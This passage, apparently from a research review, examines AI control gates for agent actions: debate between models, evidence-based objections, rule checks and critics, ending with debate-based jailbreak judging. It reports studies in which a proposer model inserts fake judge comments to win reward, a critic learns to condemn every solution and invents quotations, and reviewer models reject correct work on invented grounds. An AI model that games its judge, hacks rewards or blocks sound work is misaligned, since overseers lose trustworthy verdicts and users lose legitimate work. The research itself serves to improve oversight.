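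Chen and colleagues then told each model to supply evidence the other had missed and to concede correct points, while a program checked that the models' quotations were exact. With the same number of tokens, this version beat both voting and repeated sampling of one model. This suggests that the problem lay more in assigning the models opposite sides than in having them discuss.

### When the judges disagree

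Majority voting can also make a judge more accurate after a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo judged each debate several times, and taking the majority of its verdicts raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. After consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, majority voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, probably because a one-sided case misleads the judge in the same way each time.

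A split vote is useful information. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that when three different models disagreed, the minority was right in about one case in four. A small statistical classifier, trained on records of the models' debates, learned when to overturn the majority, and 81.2% of its changes were correct. A language model given the same task lost more correct answers than it recovered.

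In the worked example, with r at 0.21, two judges would disagree about roughly 67 of the 10,000 actions, and four or five of those would be dangerous. Asking the user about all 67 might not help much, because users would stop fewer than one of the dangerous actions if they refused only 13.6% of them, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Blocking all 67 would stop every dangerous one, and the agent could look for a safer way to do the task. The operator could also use an adversarial pair only for these 67 actions, which would add little to the total cost, but the language model's poor result in He's experiment is a reason to test this first. With any of these options, the gate would still let through the 1.2 dangerous actions that both judges allowed.

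## The case for evidence over argument

Votes and debates both rely on models' judgments, and many models can make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for software flaws in which ten model reviewers unanimously endorsed a report of a security flaw that did not exist. In total, more than 80 agents had accepted the report, including some whose job was to attack such findings. Another agent then disproved it by testing the actual program. In the same project, reviewers unanimously rejected a flaw that turned out to be real.

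On this view, which objections can stop an action and what facts must support them matter more than how many models argue. An evidence gate's mechanical check defines those objections and the required facts in advance.

Such a check would stop many false objections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code. Some models invented requirements, some imagined crashes that nothing in the code suggested, and some alleged faulty logic without giving a counterexample. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs, and it advises teams to treat a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify. A gate built on such a reviewer would let few bad actions through but would block many good ones. Letting only verified objections block an action would reduce these mistaken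 blocks, but it would also discard any true objection that nobody could verify.

### One review under two rules

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured how much the rule itself matters. In each task, one model had to rule out any of seven options that failed a protected constraint, then propose the best overall option from the rest. In the main set of tasks, the options were policies represented as points in a space, and each of seven imaginary people had a preferred point. The model had to find the policies close enough to one protected person's point and propose the one with the smallest total weighted distance to all seven people's points.

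A second call to the same model reviewed the proposal by filling in a form with the proposal's values on the constraint, whether the proposal broke it, and a recommended option with its values. Ali then applied two rules to the same form. Under *broad override*, the recommendation took effect whenever the software could read the form. Under the evidence gate, it took effect only if the form correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the recommended option satisfied it. A program checked this by comparing the numbers with the task data.

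Ali tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each reviewed 96 of these spatial tasks three times, with the proposal being first the correct option, then one that broke the constraint, and then one that was compliant but suboptimal. A second set of 96 tasks replaced the policies with portfolios of public projects, which had to stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the final decision was the best option under the evidence gate than under broad override.

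| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Violating proposals | Compliant but suboptimal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad override, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals. The evidence gate spoiled none, which follows from its design, since nobody can validly show that a correct proposal breaks the constraint. But the gate also stops reviewers from improving proposals that already comply, as the last column shows, and reviewers were good at this on the portfolio tasks. Among proposals that broke no constraint, the gate did better on average than broad override only if more than 46% were already correct with Qwen as reviewer, or more than 68% with Mistral.

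That drawback matters less for a gate on an agent's actions, which only has to block unacceptable actions and can let clumsy but harmless ones through. Another drawback is that if a dangerous action left no trace in the data the reviewer received, a valid objection to it would fail the check, and the gate's false-negative rate would rise. Ali's experiment hardly tests this, because every violation was visible in that data and valid objections almost always passed. A program could also have found those violations without a reviewer. A reviewer is more useful when evidence is hard to find but easy to check, like a solution to one of the NP problems in the theory of debate.

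The models' own proposals give a less artificial mixture of right and wrong choices. Qwen chose the best option in only 8 of the 96 spatial tasks. Its broad review corrected 2 wrong choices but spoiled 7 of the 8 right ones, while the evidence gate allowed 1 correction and spoiled none. Mistral's broad review corrected 6 wrong choices but spoiled all 4 right ones. With the gate, none of these choices changed.

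The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the reviewers to make unnecessary changes. So Ali repeated the test on 48 tasks, this time letting the reviewers explicitly choose to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Neither model ever escalated. Qwen now retained all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 suboptimal ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, three of them with options that broke the constraint, and repaired 47 of the 48 violations.

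The same instruction thus made one reviewer object less and left the other intervening as much as before. The evidence gate would have blocked all of Mistral's harmful replacements of correct proposals. It would not have stopped the 19 violations Qwen accepted, because the gate only determines which objections are binding, and Qwen raised none in those cases.

### Looking for evidence against an action

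Ali's reviewers had all the relevant facts in front of them, but a reviewer of an agent's action may have to look for them. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a check should look for evidence that an action is wrong.

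The BlackSwan procedure holds back any action that would change something. The model first states what the action should accomplish, then lists specific ways it could be wrong, each tied to a part of the code it is about to run. It finalizes this list before testing the suspicions against earlier results or new read-only calls, and marks each one as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved. One confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent then drafts another using what it found. Unresolved suspicions don't stop the action.

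Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications. A Qwen3.5-27B agent completed 58.4% of the 417 harder tasks with no check and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence supporting an action, reached 63.5% when Oh and colleagues reimplemented it and 69.8% in its developers' report. BlackSwan also raised the success rate on a simulated shopping site from 38.1% to 50.8%.

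Another experiment, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, varied the direction of the search and when the model committed to a list.

| What the model looked for | List fixed before testing | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped only when the model listed its concerns before testing them. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises and tests concerns together tends to raise those it expects to resolve easily. With a fixed list, it has to reach a verdict on every concern. It would be easy to require a challenger to do the same.

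BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. It rejected the last action in 20.7% of tasks that failed and 2.9% of tasks that succeeded, while ACCORD rejected the last action slightly more often in successful tasks than in failed ones. Rejecting over half of all examined actions is tolerable when the agent can revise them, but not when every rejection interrupts a user. With three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an unchecked agent, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

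BlackSwan uses the same model to propose an action, flag a possible problem with it and judge whether an observation confirms the problem, so it is not a strict evidence gate. Task completion is also a loose measure of safety, because the most common error was omitting a required change. Unwanted changes are the most relevant measure, since a gate is meant to prevent them, and there were 26% fewer with BlackSwan than with ACCORD.

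### How much of the gain comes from rules

For some actions, no model needs to judge the evidence. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline's booking agent. The agent had a written policy to follow, but its tools carried out any well-formed request, so if it cancelled a non-refundable ticket, the tool reported success. The researchers added four short programs that compared each proposed change with the booking database and rejected any change that broke a rule.

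With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when the test was repeated with three times as many runs. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single set of runs. No judge took part, so the whole gain came from the rules and the reasons they returned to the agent. In one task, the user lied to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Two groups of agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while the groups without them did so in at most one of 16. A defender could have repeated the user's story persuasively, but the story doesn't affect a program that reads the booking.

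Mechanical rules can still be wrong. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the baggage rule stopped 42 calls, only 2 of them correctly, while the cancellation rule stopped 161, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all the improvement. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the policy, extra rules added nothing. The researchers also tested the rules on tasks they had already seen when they wrote them, so new tasks might expose more mistakes.

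*Think Before You Act* (2026) combined rules with a judge on the same airline tasks. A model translated the airline's policy into code and yes-or-no questions. Before each change to a booking, the code checked facts such as dates and amounts, and a separate judge model answered the questions about the conversation. If a check failed, the action went back to the agent, at most twice. A test with GPT-4.1 as the agent examined the effects of the code and the judge separately.

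| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, with no check | 50.0% |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

Code alone produced 18 of the 22 points gained. Adding the judge contributed the other 4, which is two tasks in a single run of 50 and could be chance. The judge alone added 7 points, so the code would have caught some of what the judge caught. An airline policy suits code unusually well because many of its rules concern dates and amounts, and a judge may contribute more where fewer rules do.

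The second row of the table is a control that other studies of gates should copy. Merely having to look again made no difference for GPT-4.1. But when gpt-oss-120b was the agent, sending back every change, or changes chosen at random, raised the share of tasks it completed in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. An apparent benefit from a challenger could likewise come entirely from the second look rather than from the objection.

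A rule also has to be enforced at the point where the action runs. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), an agent whose checks depended on the phase of the conversation made unauthorised changes at a rate of 4.4%. A rule that blocked any change before a logged verification reduced the rate to zero in 96 runs.

### When an accurate warning does harm

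Stopping an agent can itself cause problems. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict from an agent's steps whether its task would fail. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

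On questions that required combining several documents, the best of four versions of these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points, and Qwen-3-8B lost between 2 and 7. Almost all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. A single reversal often made it abandon a correct answer and start searching.

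Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only when p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 tasks in a simulated household, the agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. A full test found a smaller gain of 2.8. On the document questions, the agents succeeded more than half the time and intervention never helped.

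With Qwen as the agent, the success rate was 51% with the critic's interventions, 49% with random interventions at the same rate, and 57% with no interventions. Even a perfect predictor that intervened only in tasks that would otherwise fail would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points across the three models.

Unlike this critic, a gate exists to prevent harm, and preventing one irreversible deletion may justify several failed tasks. A gate also intervenes far less often, which keeps d small, because d counts every task that would have succeeded, including those the gate never touches. Still, the false-positive rate can understate the damage from wrongful blocks, because one block may ruin a long task. An operator can measure that damage by running the same tasks with and without the gate.

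What the agent learns from a block may also matter. The standard warning in these experiments contained no facts about the task. Longer explanations written by the agent's own model helped Qwen slightly but cut MiniMax's success from 36.7% to 24.7%. BlackSwan rejected more than half of the actions it examined and still raised success, perhaps because each rejection came with an observation the agent could use. The experiments used different agents and tasks, so this explanation is untested.

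### What a program cannot check

The main objection to evidence gates is that many bad actions break no rule a program could test. Of 260 labelled calls in *Think Before You Act*, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those showed no violation on any question drawn from the policy. The questions covered what the airline allowed, but these calls got the customer's request wrong. Similarly, most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode came from misread consent. Reddy and colleagues say their method cannot handle ambiguity or human judgement. Oh and colleagues report that BlackSwan may repeatedly raise the same unresolved suspicion when an instruction has several plausible readings, and they suggest asking the user when this happens.

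Some judgements can be reduced to facts. *Bounded Loops* (2026) replaces the requirement that an objective be "measurable" with a test for a numeric target, a unit and a date. The test is exact, but it would pass a plan to sell one extra ticket by 2099. A program can similarly test for consent by checking whether the user's message names the branch that the agent wants to delete. This test would reject "delete the ones we discussed", even though the user may have consented, and would accept "don't delete release-2" unless it handled negation. Proportion is even harder to reduce to facts. An operator can cap the number of files an agent may delete at once, but no fact about the files determines the right cap.

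Another approach is to let a judgement count as evidence, provided the record shows who made it. *PRIME* (2026) lets a model or a person enter a judgement in a ledger as an *attestation*. A program then authorises a conclusion if the ledger contains everything the rules require, but it does not check whether the attestations are true. If a model attests that the user consented, the gate depends on that model's reading, just as it would with a single judge. For consent, the gate should accept only an attestation from the user.

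### A challenger that has to cite facts

An adversarial pair can adopt part of this approach without giving up argument. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one model review 100 real sets of proposed code changes while a second model, the critic, checked the review. They used F1 to score how well the final reviews matched human reviewers' comments. When the critic could only agree or disagree, the pair scored 0.457, below a single reviewer's 0.495. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in.

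Qiu and Gill then made the critic label each disagreement either as evidence, with a citation to the code, or as a mere concern. The reviewer had to revise its finding in response to evidence and give its own citation to the code to settle a concern, so a confident tone could no longer end the dispute. The score rose to 0.533 with only the prompts changed.

Instructions like these work only if the models follow them, but software can enforce part of the requirement. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program accepts a judge's verdict that a claim is true or false only if the judge has identified a passage as supporting it. Otherwise, the program records "not enough information". In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor whose citations must pass a check by code before they can support a block. It stopped 86% of actions that advanced an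 attack and wrongly blocked 6 to 8% of the others. The strongest alternative stopped 44 to 47% and wrongly blocked 16 to 33%. In both systems, the program confirms at most that a passage exists, and a model still decides what it implies.

A check that someone can run again is stronger than an argument. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an objection counts as a refutation only if a model has run a test, the result is conclusive and the software has stored what is needed to repeat it. Ordinary code computes the final verdict, and no model can award a pass. One model writes the requirements from the task without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow its goal unnoticed. On 36 tasks with both good and bad attempts, this method picked a successful attempt 30 times, compared with 24 when the same model scored transcripts.

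The method judged finished work. Checking an agent while it worked made the run about ten times slower. Models still choose the tests. In two of the six failures, the system rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally.

In the branch-cleanup case, a challenger could be required to submit a source or a read-only command with each objection. The software would then treat the challenger's objections differently.

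| Challenger's objection | What it must cite | What the software can confirm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches hold work missing from the main branch | The branch names and a git command | Whether git lists any missing commits | Blocks if it does |
| Two branches belong to a colleague | The author of each commit | Whether the author is someone else | Asks the user |
| The user never mentioned the server | The user's full request | The wording, but not the meaning | Asks the user |
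| Deleting seven branches is excessive | Nothing that settles it | Nothing | Goes on record only |

If the challenger falsely claimed that one of the five redundant branches held unmerged work, git would list no missing commits and the objection would be dropped before the judge read it. The test can also be wrong. Some teams combine a branch's commits into one new commit when they merge, and git then lists the originals as missing even though the main branch contains their changes. An operator should therefore count how often each test is right, as Reddy and colleagues did for their baggage rule. The form should also stay short. When Ali asked for one more number on the spatial tasks, 38 of Mistral's 288 forms became unreadable, and compliance on the violating proposals fell from 100% to 85%.

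Since the defender carries the burden of proof for an irreversible deletion, it should have to show, by the same kind of test, that the main branch contains everything on each branch the agent wants to delete. Five of the seven branches would pass, and deleting them would lose no work, although the user might still have wanted to keep them. The other two would fail, and the gate would ask the user about them even if the challenger had missed them.

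## Does hearing both sides make the judge more accurate?

An adversarial pair is worth using only if the judge gives better verdicts after hearing a defender and a challenger than it would alone. Most experiments on this use questions with two possible answers, one of them right. The experimenters compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy under consultancy or when it answers without help.

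Debate has beaten consultancy in most experiments. Its results against direct answering are much less consistent, and they depend largely on whether the debaters know something the judge does not. The comparison with direct answering matters more for a gate that leaves out the agent's argument for its action.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Parrish and co-authors ran the earliest of these experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on texts several thousand words long. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither one nor two rounds of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

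*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with the same test. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debating team, had read the story, but the judges never saw it. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine, so a round revealed at most about 2% of an average story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

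The stories were fictional, so the judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates, the judge started by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55%. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates, compared with 74% after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

Michael and colleagues also found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The researchers therefore expect more skilful speakers to make judges more accurate after debate and less accurate after consultancy. But when GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

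A year later, models could debate well enough to help the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran three-round debates on the same kind of story, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters. Each debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive one. The judges were another copy of GPT-4 Turbo and paid annotators.

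| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story, no debate | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate improved accuracy by 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. More persuasive debaters therefore made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This supports a central claim of debate theory, that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

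The last row of the table weakens the case for using debate in a gate, because a model judge that read the story made far fewer mistakes than one that heard a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues add that the judges in that study did better when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they also saw the arguments, and that extra rounds didn't help. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving the judge genuine passages from a text it could not read.

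### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether debate would still help a judge that had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. In three of their nine tasks, only the debaters could see the source text. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

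When judges couldn't see the source text, all except Gemma 7B were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or direct answering. But every judge, even those weaker than the two debaters, was most accurate when it read the text itself and answered directly.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 improved with debate (p ≈ 0.04), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B got worse, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, also got worse. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did about equally well.

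Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from a test of common misconceptions. In half of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. A defender could do the same with an ambiguous instruction such as "clean up old branches", choosing a reading that permits the agent's action.

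These models are now old, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that training might improve judges, since developers usually train models to answer questions rather than to judge debates. But the difficulty remains with newer models. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

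Consultancy is easy to beat because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Let a be the probability that the judge believes a consultant who is right, and b the probability that it believes one who is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

½ + (a − b)/2.

A judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%, even if the consultant would always choose the right answer if free to. In the study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, the model judge that scored 54% was only 8 percentage points more likely to believe a consultant who was right than one who was wrong.

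Michael and colleagues chose the even split to model a worst case of training by human feedback, in which people reward answers that sound right because they can't tell which ones are right. The split also gives consultancy and debate the same starting odds.

Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that researchers should compare debate with a stronger alternative. In Roger's proposal, developers train the consultant to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side. After training, they accept whichever answer it chooses. The training pushes even a dishonest consultant towards the truth, provided the truth is easier to argue for. When a falsehood is easier to argue for, ordinary consultancy would fail too.

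Open consultancy could even be more accurate than debate. Suppose the true answer has the more convincing argument on 60% of questions, but the consultant can't predict which ones. Its best policy is to always argue for the true answer, so it would choose correctly every time. A debate judge that picked the more convincing argument would be right only 60% of the time.

This example assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge hears the other side. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study, rejected that assumption in a reply to Roger. A judge who hears one argument at a time might accept both an argument that √3 is rational and an argument that it is irrational. In a debate the judge has to compare them, and Khan expects much of the benefit to come from that comparison. But Khan agreed that open consultancy is the better baseline for *AI control*, the study of how to use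 models safely even if they may be working against their users. A gate is a control measure, so Khan's point about the baseline applies to gates too.

When the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, the judge's accuracy also depends on how often the consultant is right. Suppose a judge believes 90% of the consultants who are right and 82% of those who are wrong. Its accuracy is 54% if consultants are right half the time and 78% if they are right 84% of the time, but in both cases it catches only 18% of the wrong answers.

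The most relevant measure for a gate is how often the judge notices that the model proposing the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues measured this by separating the cases where the model had chosen the right answer from those where it had chosen the wrong one. Without an opponent, the judge was about equally likely to believe the model in both cases. Adding an opponent to dispute the model's choice led the judge to reject many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

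In a gate, the same change would lower the false-negative rate and raise the false-positive rate, which can be a good tradeoff for irreversible actions. This is some of the better evidence for assigning a challenger. However, the judge that missed so many errors had just read a one-sided argument for the answer, which a gate's judge doesn't have to read. The comparison doesn't show how many of those errors a judge working alone would have caught.

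The experiment doesn't settle Roger's argument either, because the consultant argued for the answer it thought was right and had not been trained to persuade. In the online discussion of the results, Roger said the most useful experiment would be to reward a consultant for persuading the judge and then check whether it still argued for what it believed.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In a reading test about an unfamiliar story, the judge has no prior opinion to change. *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) instead used controversial claims and grouped judges by whether they started with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate did better than consultancy, according to Carro and colleagues. Models that role-played people with particular backgrounds were more accurate judges than real people or models without such roles.

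Carro and colleagues ran a larger study in 2026, with 507 people in five experiments and eight models as judges. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments. One was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

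The experimenters arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. This helps explain why accuracy in the debate-only experiment began at 41.3%, worse than guessing. After the debate it rose to 57.6%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Consultancy, in which judges hear one-sided advice, did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

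Debate corrected many of the judges' false beliefs but did not make the judges reliable. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 92 people tossing coins would get 53 or more right about one time in eleven. Combining judges helped. When groups of people voted after a debate, with more weight for confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy.

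The results for model judges were mixed. The table shows six of the eight, without any beliefs planted by the experimenters.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance and may be due to chance. But its accuracy also fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Sonnet 4 seems to have abandoned correct answers when a persuasive model argued against them, and the honest opponent in the debates did not prevent this.

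Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge facts it lacks. The model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they started with high accuracy and had little to learn, while many of the human judges had more to learn. The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. As in the study by Kenton and colleagues, debate did not help the weakest judges, perhaps because they could not evaluate the arguments, and it may do little for a judge nearly as capable as the debaters. Carro and colleagues did not vary this gap directly, so this explanation is tentative.

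Another test used instructions to give the model judges a true or false belief about each topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, so hearing both sides moved it further towards the belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of the judges may simply have been playing a role, because the instructions asked them to answer from the assigned point of view, though also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

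Gates also use instructions that make their judges lean one way, such as auto mode's first-stage instruction to err on the side of blocking. If a gate's judge behaved like Sonnet 4, adding a debate would make it lean further in that direction. An operator can check for this by running the same debates with a neutral instruction and with the gate's own instruction.

### Training models to win debates

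The experiments so far used people or prompted models, but the theory of debate is about models trained by debating each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model this way on stories hidden from the judge. As the model got better at winning debates, the judge became slightly but significantly more accurate. Training a single consultant was less productive. The judge could not tell how strong the other answer was or compare arguments side by side, and the consultant could more easily exploit the judge's weaknesses because no opponent was there to object.

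Two studies from 2026 trained models on mathematics problems, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Both used a proposer, a critic and a weaker model as judge. They mainly measured whether the proposer's solutions improved, because developers would use the trained proposer without a debate. A gate relies on the judge's verdicts, which can get worse even while the proposer improves, so an improved proposer doesn't show that the judge has become more accurate.

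*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, debate training produced more accurate solutions than training the proposer without a critic. But in the version where each side gave a reply, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training continued. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A more capable judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend.

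Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, gave it no reason to be honest, and always let it speak last. The results come from one training run per arrangement, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* was more successful at keeping the judge reliable, partly because it limited the critic's length. In its comparison run, which had no critic, the proposer learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Over the course of training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not develop these tricks, and the judge continued to check solutions step by step.

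The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations, which a program could have caught, or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

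In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a critic with access to the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was inconsistent or resistant to changing its verdict. An operator with enough labelled actions to train a good challenger may therefore do better to train that model as the judge.

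It is unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that, in preliminary runs, a fixed critic was no better than having none. But in Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiment, a prompted critic helped on some tasks, and choosing its most effective critiques helped almost no further. The results may differ because sampling applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run.

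### What this means for a gate

A gate's judge already sees the proposed action. If it also has the agent's record, the closest experiments are those that hid nothing from the judge. They give little reason to expect that a defender and a challenger will improve its verdicts, and the pair may make them worse. The most convenient design, which uses one model in all three roles, resembles the setup in which Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate. An operator should therefore give the judge the relevant facts first, and add advocates only if tests on real actions show a further improvement.

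Auto mode's classifier doesn't see what tools return, so it is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. Arguments from models that have seen the results could help it considerably. In the branch-cleanup case, a challenger could quote the two lines of the listing that name the colleague's branches, and software could confirm that the listing contains them.

Judges in the story experiments did better with quotations alone, so the operator should also test a version in which each side submits only confirmed quotations. That would remove the rationalisations of both the agent and the advocates. It wouldn't remove planted instructions entirely, because a genuine line from a tool's output can contain one, but keeping the quotations short would reduce the risk.

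The accuracy figures don't apply to a gate, because the two answers in these experiments were equally likely to be right, while nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless. A gate's judge would have to require much stronger evidence of danger before blocking an action, and none of these experiments tested how debate affects a judge with such a high threshold.

Opposing arguments may be more useful to the person who receives an escalated action. People judged more accurately after debates in several of these studies. They usually have less information about the action than the models do, but only they know what they meant by the request. A permission prompt could show one short argument for deleting the seven branches and one against, instead of the command alone. Users who approve nearly every prompt may not read the arguments, so an operator should repeat Anthropic's test of ordinary prompts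 with the new format.

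## Tests of opposing judges on safety decisions

The debates in the last section were mostly about questions with one right answer. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 set models against each other to decide whether something is safe, which is closer to a gate's decision. They judge text that a model has already written, and none of them blocks an action. Compared with a single judge, they also add an opponent, a rubric or written policy, and many more model calls, so an improvement is evidence that opposition helps only if the researchers tested the other additions separately.

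### A critic and a defender judging jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* tested a system that decides whether a jailbreak worked. A model first screens out obvious refusals and picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the case as a rubric. A critic then points out violations and gives a risk level, and a defender offers a more innocent reading and its own risk level. They debate for up to three rounds, stopping early if they reach the same risk level or start repeating themselves. A judge then reads the exchange and scores the reply from 1 to 10, and the software converts the score into a verdict.

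The researchers had people label 11,100 replies from 11 model configurations to 100 harmful requests, sent either directly or through one of 11 jailbreak methods. They measured agreement with these labels using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
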